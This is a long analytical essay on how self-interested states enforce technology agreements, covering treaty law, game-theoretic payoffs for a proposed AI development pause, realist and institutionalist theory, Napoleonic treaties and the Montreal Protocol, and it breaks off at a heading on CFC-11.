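# Enforcing international agreements on technology among self-interested states

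## What enforcement means without a world government

States make agreements about technology because each wants something from the others that it cannot get alone. They have agreed to cap their missiles, stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restrict who can obtain sensitive machinery, and since 2023 they have signed declarations about artificial intelligence. Inside a country, someone who breaks a contract faces a court backed by bailiffs and police. States have no such authority above them, so enforcement between them means whatever makes a state lose more than it gains by breaking an agreement, whoever imposes the loss. According to a remark attributed to Napoleon Bonaparte, governments keep a promise "only when they are forced, or when it is to their advantage", and much of the scholarship on treaties amounts to an argument about whether that is right.

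The attribution is shaky. The line appears in Napoleon Guide's *Napoleon on Politics & Power*, a web page of several dozen aphorisms, none with a date or source. Lists like this deserve suspicion. The same page has "History is a set of lies agreed upon", which the novelist Shannon Selin, in *10 Napoleon Bonaparte Quotes in Context*, traced to a conversation on St Helena in November 1816. Napoleon's companion Las Cases recorded a milder remark there, that the truth of history is "a fable agreed upon". The page distorts Napoleon's meaning more when it quotes him calling the throne "only a bench covered with velvet". In the speech that Selin quotes, he mentioned the wood and velvet only to dismiss them, and went on to say, "No, I am the throne".

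Older printed collections contain similar remarks. Honoré de Balzac gathered 525 of Napoleon's maxims, and the Spanish edition, Bonaparte's *Máximas y pensamientos*, does not include this one. But maxim 339 is that treaties hold for as long as interests agree, and maxim 78 is that fear and interest are the only two levers that move people. A later compiler could easily have combined the two. Herold's *The Mind of Napoleon* (1955) would be the place to look for a proper source, because it labels extracts by occasion and date. A blog post of the same title (2022) includes one labelled "Conversation, 1805". Until somebody finds a label of that kind for the remark, the evidence supports only calling it "attributed". Napoleon would be an unreliable witness anyway. According to the introductory essay in Bertaut's *Napoleon in His Own Words* (1916), he spoke for immediate effect and did not worry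 about consistency, and the Napoleon Guide list includes "Force is the law of animals, men are ruled by conviction" a few dozen lines below the remark about promises.

The remark is still useful because it makes two claims that evidence can support or undermine. The first is that a state that would rather break a promise will keep it if other states can and will punish a breach heavily, through sanctions or military threat, and will otherwise break it. The second is that a state keeps a promise only as long as it benefits from doing so, counting what it gains from other states keeping theirs. The word "only" rules out every other reason a government might have, such as legal habit, pressure from its own courts, or inertia.

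The claim about advantage explains nothing if whatever a state does counts as proof that it saw some advantage in doing it, because then no conduct could disprove the claim. To test it, a researcher has to choose a measure of advantage before looking at the conduct, such as a price, a military balance, or the size of an industry that stands to lose.

### How a treaty binds

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Most of the ground rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. The central duty, in Article 26, is that the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith. Good faith matters a lot for agreements on technology because rules about machines date quickly, and a party can often find a machine that the drafters did not think of.

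Article 60 covers the case where a party fails in this duty. A "material" breach is either an outright repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, it gives the other side the right to suspend or terminate the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, all the others, acting together, may do the same. A state that the breach hits especially hard may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Where one party's breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own performance. These remedies only allow injured states to stop keeping their own promises, so they put pressure on the offender only if it still wants those promises kept.

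States can also leave. Under Article 54 a party may go on whatever terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. Where a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 contains a presumption against walking out, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The UN Charter, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is an agreement without a termination clause. (Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time.)

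Article 62 also allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but the conditions are narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, their consent must have rested on the old circumstances, and the change must transform the obligations they still have to perform. Hungary invoked changed circumstances to leave a dam project on the Danube, and the International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. Finke suggests that an AI treaty would most plausibly meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But everyone can already see that danger, and a change the parties foresaw does not qualify. Negotiators who worry about it would do better to write it into the withdrawal clause.

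Withdrawal clauses usually require notice, and a longer notice period gives the remaining parties more warning. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. He imagines an outsider that has just bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build data centres. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve, so a longer notice period could hold the members back while the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed. It also suits a state that wants to leave, because the remaining states have only those four months to prepare for a former partner that, unlike the outsider, may already have its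 data centres.

### Why courts and the Security Council seldom compel a major power

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, whether for that case, through a treaty clause or by a standing declaration. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), only Britain has a standing declaration. Article 94 of the UN Charter requires the losing state to comply with the court's judgment. If that state refuses, the winner may take the matter to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Any permanent member can veto such a resolution, including one directed at itself.

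Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that question, and stopped taking part. In June 1986 the Court found that the United States had violated customary law and a 1956 friendship treaty. Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to call for compliance. That October, eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991. In March 2022, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them.

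Weaker states are less able to resist enforcement. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly over the next decade. But a permanent member can weaken sanctions by protecting the target. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The institutions most like a world government can therefore apply real force to a small state without a powerful protector, but very little to the states that lead in missiles, chips or AI.

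Some proposals for AI agreements try to build enforcement into the hardware, so that each party holds keys to the others' AI data centres and can stop the work there by withholding them. Finke hopes for something like this but also plans for the case where it doesn't exist. In that case, Finke argues, only minor material factors would bind the great powers, and their main reason to comply would be the damage a violation does to a state's reputation. That is a weak incentive because, as Finke adds, a good reputation is especially valuable to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade with the others, and nobody knows whether a state with advanced AI would still need much from states without it.

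### How promises fail

A state can escape the limits of an agreement in several ways. It may cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but ran a large germ-weapons programme. It may breach the agreement openly, as Germany did in March 1935 when it announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. It may withdraw lawfully, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving the required six months' notice. Or it may follow the wording of an agreement but defeat its purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited aircraft carriers but did not count ships of 10,000 tons or less as carriers, so Japan's navy designed the *Ryūjō* to stay within that threshold.

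These problems call for different remedies. Secret cheating calls for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. Verification does not help with an open breach, because everyone already has the facts and the uncertainty is whether anyone will act on them. A lawful withdrawal gives the other parties no grounds for legal complaint, however much it hurts them, and they can only prepare. The naval powers dealt with the gap illustrated by the *Ryūjō* when they redrafted the definition in 1930.

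These cases are not always easy to tell apart. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its later bombs count as breaches only if it never properly left, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Asking whether a treaty "works" also confuses compliance with participation and effectiveness. A state complies when its conduct matches what the agreement requires of it. Participation is whether states join at all. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear weapons don't violate it and wouldn't appear in a record of members' compliance. Effectiveness is whether the problem that prompted the agreement gets smaller. In Finke's example of a cap on training computation, every party could respect the cap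 and AI systems would still improve, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. Defenders of treaties could therefore cite the compliance rate while critics cite the problems that remain, and both could have their facts right.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the enforcement problem in its simplest form. Each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. To defect is to benefit from the other side's restraint without restraining oneself. Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* and assigns numbers to the four possible outcomes. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

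| | State B restrains itself | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains itself | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| State A defects | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The figures are illustrative. They combine the value a country puts on survival and strategic control with the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" the values chosen for survival and control. The ranking of the four outcomes produces the dilemma, and their exact sizes affect only how hard it is to escape.

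If State B holds back, State A gets 2.5 by holding back too and 3.2 by racing, a gain of 0.7. If B races, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing, a gain of 0.4. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by holding back. This happens even though neither has made a mistake or wished the other harm. Promising beforehand to hold back does not help, because a promise changes none of the payoffs.

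The table also shows that joining and complying are separate decisions. A state deciding whether to sign compares the 2.5 it gets from a working agreement with the 1.0 it gets from having none, so it signs gladly. Once it has joined, it compares the 2.5 with the 3.2 it could get by cheating while the other side complies, so its eagerness to sign is not evidence that it will keep to the agreement. Gan therefore sets two conditions, one for participation and one for deterrence, and an agreement has to meet both.

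Enforcement has to reduce a defecting state's payoff by more than 0.7. A penalty of 0.8, if certain, would be enough. Defection would then bring 2.4 against a restrained partner and 0.2 against another defector, and restraint would be the better choice in either case. If the defector expected to escape detection half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 1.4. This is the simplest form of the claim about force, and it leaves open who would impose the penalty and why they would do so.

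The ranking depends on what governments believe. A government that thinks racing would probably end in catastrophe, even if it raced alone, might prefer joint restraint to unanswered defection. It would then not want to cheat, and would need only assurance that the other side felt the same. The table also assumes two states, each acting as a single decision-maker and choosing only once. Self-interest can't sustain the agreement in the table because the states choose only once. A state that expects to face the same partner again next year risks losing future payoffs of 2.5 if it cheats to gain 3.2 once.

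## The view that states keep promises only under force or for advantage

Realist scholars of international relations, who explain what states do by power and insecurity, doubt that the prospect of meeting the same partner again next year is much of a safeguard, because a state that loses badly this year may not survive that long. The view is much older than the academic school. Its best-known line comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651): "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Hobbes was writing mainly about individuals, who could escape the problem by setting up a sovereign strong enough to frighten them all into keeping their agreements. States had no such sovereign. Hobbes described them expanding for the sake of security, claiming that somebody might invade, and trying to weaken their neighbours by open force and secret manoeuvres. He thought they did this justly if they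 had no other way to be safe.

Baruch Spinoza applied the same reasoning to treaties a generation later and came very close to the remark attributed to Napoleon. He wrote that a treaty stands for as long as the motive for making it, which is "fear of hurt or hope of gain". Once that motive is gone, either state may break the treaty without being treacherous. A state that complains of deception should blame its own folly in trusting its welfare to a state that puts its own welfare above all else. Spinoza also held that a ruler has a duty to break a promise he finds is harming his subjects. But he thought that a treaty with more members binds each of them more tightly, because each is weaker against the rest.

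Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) did much to establish realism in American universities, conceded more to law. He thought states observe most international rules most of the time without being compelled, because most rules suit everybody. In his view, power decides whether states comply only for the minority of rules that directly affect their relative strength. If he is right, a high rate of compliance across all treaties is weak evidence that states will keep those few, since most treaties are routine.

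John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) reached a similar conclusion just after the Cold War, when Western governments hoped that institutions would keep the peace in Europe. It starts from five assumptions: states have no authority above them, each has some means of attacking the others, none can be certain what the others intend, all want above all to survive, and all think strategically about how to do so, though they may miscalculate. Together these assumptions give every state a reason to fear the others and to want more power than the others have, even if no state is aggressive by nature. Institutions, which Mearsheimer defines as the rules that states negotiate for cooperating and competing, then "largely mirror the distribution of power". States still make deals, even with rivals. Mearsheimer's example is the arms control agreements of the Cold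 War, which he thinks were possible because they roughly matched the balance of power and dealt with fears of cheating.

### Relative gains

The prisoner's dilemma captures the fear of cheating, but in the usual version each state considers only its own payoff. Mearsheimer thinks a state that fears its partner must also consider how much the partner gains, because the partner may turn a larger gain into weapons.

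The political scientist Joseph Grieco, on whose work Mearsheimer draws, wrote this as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

A deal's worth to a state can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose that sharing a technology would bring State A a gain of 2 and State B a gain of 4. If k is 0, A considers only its own gain and signs. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 1 to A, which still signs. If k is above 1, the deal's value to A is negative, and A turns it down even though it would have made A richer. If the gains were split at 3 each, A would sign whatever k is. States can split money easily enough, but they can't readily split a lead in radar or chip design.

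The problem remains even when the terms are equal, because a state that cheats gains a lead over its partner. With Gan's payoffs, a penalty sure to be imposed had to be just over 0.7 to deter a state that cared only about its own payoff. If k is 0.5, a moderate concern for relative gains, cheating a restrained partner is worth 3.2 plus half of the cheat's 2.6 lead, or 4.5 in all, against 2.5 for restraint. Each unit of penalty now reduces the value of cheating by 1.5, because it lowers the cheat's payoff and also narrows its lead. The penalty therefore has to exceed about 1.3, nearly twice as much as before, to enforce the same agreement.

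States should worry most about cheating where a lead can quickly become a victory. Mearsheimer sees what Charles Lipson called a "special peril of defection" in military affairs, because new weapons can shift the balance so fast that a state that cheats can defeat its victim before the victim responds. Arms controllers call such a breach a breakout. By contrast, a state whose partner cheats on a tariff agreement loses some sales and can raise its own tariff the next month. Mearsheimer also rejects a sharp division between military and economic matters, since armies depend on economies and many technologies have uses in both.

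His evidence that governments reason like this comes largely from technology and from deals between allies. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over international communications worried very little about cheating but a great deal about who gained more. Michael Mastanduno found the same worry about gains in American policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Grieco found it in how the United States and the European Community carried out agreements on non-tariff trade barriers.

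This is decent evidence that governments care whether others gain more than they do, but much weaker evidence for the realist explanation that they care because they fear for their survival. The United States was not expecting Japan to attack. In a footnote, Mearsheimer agrees with the political scientist Robert Powell that fear for survival can hardly account for American bargaining with the European Community, and he suggests other motives, such as helping national firms get ahead of foreign ones. Powell argues that relative gains matter little when existing weapons make aggression so damaging to the aggressor that nobody expects it. Mearsheimer replies that this is a realist argument too, which seems right. It also means that k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, is not fixed, since a new weapon that favours the attacker can raise it.

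In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that three of the theory's five assumptions, those about uncertain intentions, survival and rationality, are either untenable or too weak to support its conclusions. The objection about survival matters most here. Slenzok thinks Mearsheimer neglects economics and treats survival as an absolute goal, when real governments have limited means and many goals. A government that weighed a small loss of security against a large gain in wealth would sometimes let its rival come out ahead.

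### Goldsmith and Posner's four patterns

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner brought a similar outlook into legal scholarship with *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that when states appear to obey the law, they are following one of four patterns of self-interested behavior. Agreements on technology include examples of all four.

In a coincidence of interest, each state does what it would have done without a rule. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, where neither much wanted to put them. In coordination, each state wants to do whatever the others do. Once ships of all countries listen for the same radio distress signal, for example, no captain gains by sending a different one. Goldsmith and Posner use "cooperation" only for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two states hold back because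 each expects the other to retaliate. The superpowers' restraint over missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a plausible case. In coercion, a strong state makes a weak one act against its own interests, as France did to Prussia in 1808.

Perfect compliance looks the same under every pattern, but the agreements fail under different conditions. The seabed ban holds until a state sees an advantage in using the seabed in a way the ban prohibits. The distress signal needs no enforcement. Restraint on missile defences lasts only if each side can see what the other is building, and a coerced promise needs military force to back it.

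On this account, law itself does not motivate states. Goldsmith and Posner deliberately leave "a preference for complying with international law" out of a state's calculation. They accept that a treaty can help by spelling out what counts as cheating, but doubt that treaties can solve a true prisoner's dilemma among many states, because punishing a cheat is a burden each member would rather leave to the others. Spinoza, by contrast, expected large memberships to help. In *The Promise of International Law*, the law professor Andrew Guzman (2006) also assumes that states are selfish and rational, but he argues that law can still constrain them in important ways, since a breach may bring retaliation or damage a state's reputation.

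### Napoleon's agreements as a test of force

Few rulers who have dictated terms to other states had as much force as Napoleon, so his agreements should show what force can do. France crushed Prussia in 1806. Under a convention of September 1808, France agreed to withdraw most of its army. In return, Prussia had to pay a huge indemnity, leave three fortresses on the Oder in French hands, and limit its army to 42,000 men for ten years, with no militia.

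In the traditional account, Prussia formally complied while training a second army in reserve. It trained young recruits, the *Krümper*, for a few weeks each, then sent them home to make room for more. In *Napoléon et Alexandre Ier*, written in the 1890s, the French historian Albert Vandal estimated that Prussia could quickly assemble 100,000 men by 1811. Estimates in the German patriotic tradition went as high as 150,000. Later historians have given lower figures. William Shanahan, who studied the Prussian reforms in the 1940s, concluded that the scheme had produced a trained reserve in the tens of thousands.

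Vandal based his total on the *Krümper*, the discharged professionals whom Prussia knew where to find, and the officers it had kept to lead them. He thought the *Krümper* unimpressive unless better soldiers stood beside them. So the cap probably failed for a more ordinary reason than the legend suggests. It limited how many men were in uniform on a given day, but Prussia's old soldiers still had their training.

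France was well placed to catch this. It had garrisons in the fortresses and detachments keeping watch along its military roads across the kingdom. Though these forces did not prevent quiet evasion, they were enough to prevent open defiance, and early in 1812 the king of Prussia signed an alliance with Napoleon and sent some 20,000 men to help invade Russia. After the retreat from Moscow had destroyed the French army, a Prussian general made his own truce with the Russians in December 1812, and Prussia declared war on France the following March.

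The Continental System, Napoleon's embargo on British trade, needed most of Europe to obey it. He proclaimed it in Berlin in November 1806, and Russia joined the next year after losing a war to him. Allies and occupied countries had to shut their ports to British goods. They lost trade at once, for the sake of a French victory that many of them did not want. Smugglers worked from British-held Heligoland and Malta. France also undercut the embargo, because it wanted customs revenue and a market for its grain. It sold its own merchants licences to trade with Britain while punishing others for doing so.

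Russia left the embargo on British trade on the last day of 1810, when Tsar Alexander I opened its ports to neutral ships, many of them carrying British cargoes, and put heavy duties on French luxuries. By then the war in Spain had drawn so many French troops out of Germany that, on Vandal's figures, a Russian invasion would at first have met only 46,000 of them. Alexander had quietly gathered 200,000 men and was planning to attack while the alliance still officially stood. Vandal treats the blockade as one grievance among several, so its cost alone does not explain Russia's departure. The two governments quarrelled openly over France's annexation of Oldenburg, whose ruler was a relative of the tsar. Alexander's deeper fear was that Napoleon would rebuild Poland out of the Duchy of Warsaw, a state Napoleon had created on Russia's border. Alexander held back in the end, but Napoleon invaded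 Russia in 1812 and lost the army on which all his other agreements depended.

This fits Spinoza's view. Prussia and Russia had promised out of fear and gained little from keeping their promises. Fear of French retaliation was their main reason to comply, and they stopped when it no longer looked so dangerous. A state that imposes such terms has to maintain the force behind them, although the terms sometimes outlive that force if the weaker state comes to want them. Japan has kept the clause renouncing war in the constitution that American occupiers drafted in 1946, although the occupation ended in 1952 and Japanese governments have stretched the wording considerably since.

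### How far "interest" can stretch

The Duchy of Warsaw is harder to classify. Its landowners could no longer export their grain by sea and were falling into debt, and the army's pay was seven months late. Yet Vandal describes Warsaw as the one place where Napoleon ruled by affection, largely because the Poles expected him to reunite their country. The Poles confirm the remark attributed to Napoleon if their hope of a future kingdom counts as an advantage, but they are an exception to it if that hope counts as national feeling, and the facts are consistent with both descriptions.

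David Golove, a legal scholar whom Guzman quotes at length, brings the same charge against Goldsmith and Posner. He complains that they guessed at motives from events, even though the decision-makers had left extensive documents, and that "it is hardly surprising that their speculations confirm their starting hypothesis". Golove re-examined one of their main cases, the disputes between Britain and the United States over neutral shipping in the American Civil War, and concluded that customary law had played a "surprisingly robust role". If he is right, that case refutes the claim that such law has no influence of its own. Guzman adds that Goldsmith and Posner assume from the outset that states act only from self-interest, so they cannot present this as a finding.

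Replying to Mearsheimer, the political scientist John Ruggie argued that US policy after 1945 is hard to explain in hindsight as plain self-interest. The United States did pursue its interests, but its officials also had plans for the United Nations, NATO and a united Europe. The realists of the time, who had thought hardest about self-interest, consistently opposed those plans.

Realists can answer that every theory of states has to simplify, and that theirs rules some things out. Guzman, despite his criticism, agrees that treating states as rational and selfish is the most promising way to study them. Goldsmith and Posner's version rules out a state that keeps a burdensome rule when nobody could penalize it for a breach. Mearsheimer's version ties interest to relative power, which gives the claim about advantage the independent measure it needs. In 1994 he wrote that NATO, having lost its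 Soviet enemy, must either disappear or reconstitute itself to fit the new balance of power. NATO went on to admit most of the Soviet Union's former allies, which fits his prediction, but so would almost any outcome except an unchanged alliance. The realists' answer is stronger when they commit themselves to a narrow measure such as military power, but they then also have to count the cases that don't fit, beginning with the haggling among allies that Mearsheimer himself cannot attribute to fear.

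## The view that agreements can be designed to enforce themselves

Other scholars accept the realist starting point but conclude that selfish states can still keep demanding agreements if the terms are right. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep, given how the others will respond to a breach. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, 200 rounds at a time. The winner, tit for tat, was the simplest of the 14 entries. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other program's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, although the new entrants had seen the first results. Tit for tat can never outscore the program it is playing against, but it won overall by sustaining long runs of cooperation with many partners and by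 punishing and forgiving defections quickly.

Robert Keohane applied the idea to international institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984). He thought governments build them largely to make such exchanges easier, since members meet regularly, agree on what counts as cheating and share information about who has cheated. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of two rivals that can leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows it would lose its own if it shot one down.

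### The arithmetic of meeting again

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 2.5 from joint restraint, 3.2 from cheating a restrained partner and 1.0 when both defect. Suppose the two states play this game every period, with no fixed end. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's, so a δ of 0.9 means that next period's payoff counts for nine tenths as much. It is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the relationship will last. Suppose also that both states follow the harshest possible rule, the grim trigger, under which they hold back until either sees a breach and then both defect forever.

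A state that complies gets 2.5 in every period, which is worth 2.5/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 3.2 once and 1.0 in every period after that, which is worth 3.2 + 1.0δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that restraint pays if

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − δ) + 1.0δ

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for one period, and the denominator is what it loses when successful cheating turns into mutual defection. A state that values the next period at least a third as much as the present one will keep the agreement.

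This assumes that the other side discovers the breach after a single period. If the breach goes unseen for n periods, the cheat collects 3.2 in each of them before dropping to 1.0, and the same steps give

δⁿ ≥ 0.32

δ has to be at least 0.75 if a breach stays hidden for four periods, and at least 0.91 if it stays hidden for twelve. A state with a δ of 0.8 would therefore keep an agreement if breaches came to light after four periods, but break the same agreement if they came to light after twelve.

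Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, where it depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag. Halving the lag therefore helps as much as halving the discount rate. With Gan's payoffs, the product has to stay below about 1.15, so a state that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would be deterred even if its partner took eleven years to detect a violation.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the formula assumes that the injured state can still push the cheat's payoff down to 1.0 once it discovers the cheating. That assumption is reasonable for a fishing quota. But after the kind of breakout that worries Mearsheimer, the cheat would keep its 3.2 or more, so no amount of patience would stop it from cheating.

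Fearon shows that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the smaller share loses less if the deal collapses. A weak state may still tolerate such a deal if having none would be worse. Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back alone, and they can go on racing indefinitely.

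### What a state can lose by a breach

In the repeated game, a state that cheats loses only its partner's cooperation. In *How International Law Works* (2008), Guzman argues that selfish states have more to fear than that. Thompson, a political scientist discussing the book, summarises the mechanisms as reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means that the injured state answers the breach with a matching breach, which usually does it little harm because it had no wish to restrain itself alone. Retaliation is a punishment, such as an embargo, that may hurt the state imposing it. Reputation means that states unaffected by the breach notice it and become warier of dealing with the offender, so nobody has to organise the penalty.

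Reciprocity and retaliation work best between two states. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a comment on Guzman's book, argues that none of the three mechanisms really applies to some treaties with many members, such as the one that created the court. A government can hardly respond to a neighbour's failure to prosecute war criminals by sheltering its own. Protecting the ozone layer raises the same difficulty, because a country that responded to illegal emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by emitting more would expose its own population to more ultraviolet light.

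*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes a way round this. Outcasting means shutting a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation and membership, and the paper traces it to medieval Iceland, which had laws and courts but no police. Members need not respond to a violation in kind. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, for example, they respond to illegal killing by turning away specimens that lack the right documents. They also ask for equivalent documents from countries outside the treaty, so a single member at either end of a sale can block it.

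Outcasting fits both halves of the remark attributed to Napoleon, since members compel a state by taking an advantage away from it. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that it has limits. A club can't threaten a state that gets nothing from it, and they cite Burma under its military government, which was so isolated that other countries had little left to withdraw. Expelling a state that contributes a lot hurts the remaining members, so they are tempted to overlook violations by powerful states. Too many expulsions can destroy the cooperation they are supposed to protect. Members also have to know who broke the rule. Port officials can check whether an oil tanker carries the equipment that a treaty requires, but they have long struggled to trace oil in the sea to the ship that spilled it.

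### Why the threat of punishment may fail

The weakness of the grim trigger is that carrying it out hurts both states. After a breach each gets 1.0 in every period, although each could get 2.5 if they forgave the breach and started again. A state that expects its partner to see this has much less reason to fear being caught. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, treats this as the central problem in drafting treaties. Large breaches call for heavy punishments, and heavy punishments usually do more harm to the states that impose them, so the threats that would deter best are also the hardest to believe. Some negotiators have written something close to a grim trigger into a treaty anyway. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's food agency, FAO, describes an agreement on a shared natural resource. If its members cannot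 agree how to remedy a violation, any of them may give notice of termination, and the agreement ends for all of them nine months later.

Adding more parties makes the problem worse. Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to make an emissions cut that costs the country 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. If all ten cut, each ends up with 6.5. But a treaty among all ten won't last if leaving carries no penalty. A country that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only the benefit of its own cut, so it gains 2.5 as long as the other nine keep cutting. Members keep leaving until only four remain. If one of them left, cutting would become a net loss for the other three and they would stop, so all four stay. The four members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each.

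With a hundred countries instead of ten, the stable treaty would still have four members. If the cut cost only 1.5, cooperation would be worth more to everyone, but the treaty would shrink to two members, because two countries would then be enough to make cutting worthwhile. This example simplifies a result that economists have found in several forms. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties in two ways and found both times that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. His *A Theory of International Co-operation* adds that how many countries are too many depends on the problem. Three can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others. But a self-enforcing treaty can hold 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small.

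Barrett concludes that getting states to join, and to stay, is harder than getting members to comply. The worst thing a member can plausibly do is behave as though it had never joined. If the other members can deter that, smaller penalties of the same kind will deter smaller breaches. He thinks the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases should have asked what the parties could enforce before spending their effort on targets and timetables.

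Patience makes agreements easier to enforce but can also make them harder to reach. States usually disagree about which deal to choose, and Fearon models this as a war of attrition. Two states hold out for their preferred terms, and both go without an agreement until one gives way. If they expect the agreement to last, better terms are worth waiting for. In his numerical example, the leaders discount the future at 10 per cent a year and the better deal is worth about 20 per cent more than the worse one. Even in the least efficient equilibrium, they settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If the leaders were more patient, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula would give about 39 per cent.

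Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks and in the early Cold War. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the decisive concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired in 1967. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was prepared to pay for an arms race while he waited for better terms. Fearon's account also offers an explanation for the haggling between allies that Grieco and Mastanduno documented. Governments may fight over their share of a trade deal because they expect to live with it for a long time, even if they do not fear that the partner will turn its gains against them.

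The cases are suggestive, but Fearon admits that discount rates are very hard to measure, and his comparisons are rough. If negotiators can choose among many possible compromises, the theory no longer clearly predicts a delay. His model also gives a reason for caution about cases in which enforcement seems not to have been a problem. States have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce, so they rarely begin negotiating one.

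### The Montreal Protocol

Writers in this tradition most often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as their example. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, far more than the four countries in the toy example. The difference is that countries faced a penalty for staying out or leaving.

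Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. In the toy example, a country gains 2.5 by leaving, so losing trade worth more than that would keep it in. The loss grows with membership, since an outsider has fewer customers and suppliers left. Barrett points out that this makes joining more like a coordination game, in which each state wants to join once enough others have.

The members also had a good reason to carry out the threat. As they cut production, factories in non-member countries could have expanded to supply the market. Blocking those factories' goods protected the members' efforts and their firms, so punishing non-members did them little harm. Barrett thinks the restrictions may break the world trade rule against discrimination, though no country had complained when he was writing. Members also threatened to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing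 them, but never did. It is hard to prove from the record that this threat mattered, because a threat that works is never carried out.

Poorer countries had done little of the damage but faced real costs. The protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay for their conversion to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol, and both soon did. Barrett argues that such payments do little by themselves to make a treaty enforceable, because someone then has to make the rich countries keep paying. But the payments made it possible to threaten poor countries with trade limits without being obviously unfair.

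Substitutes made compliance much cheaper. Aerosol makers already had other propellants, and the large chemical companies could develop and sell replacement refrigerants. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated around then that the cuts would bring the United States benefits worth many times their cost, even if the country acted alone. For the richest members, then, the protocol was close to what Goldsmith and Posner call a coincidence of interest. The trade limits mattered most for countries that would otherwise have stayed out.

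Russia tested the arrangement in the mid-1990s, when it warned that it would miss its deadline. The other parties threatened, more implicitly than explicitly, to restrict its trade, and Barrett argues that the threat worked. Donor countries also helped pay to close the Russian plants, which stopped production in 2000, so the threat was not the only reason they closed.

### The return of CFC-11

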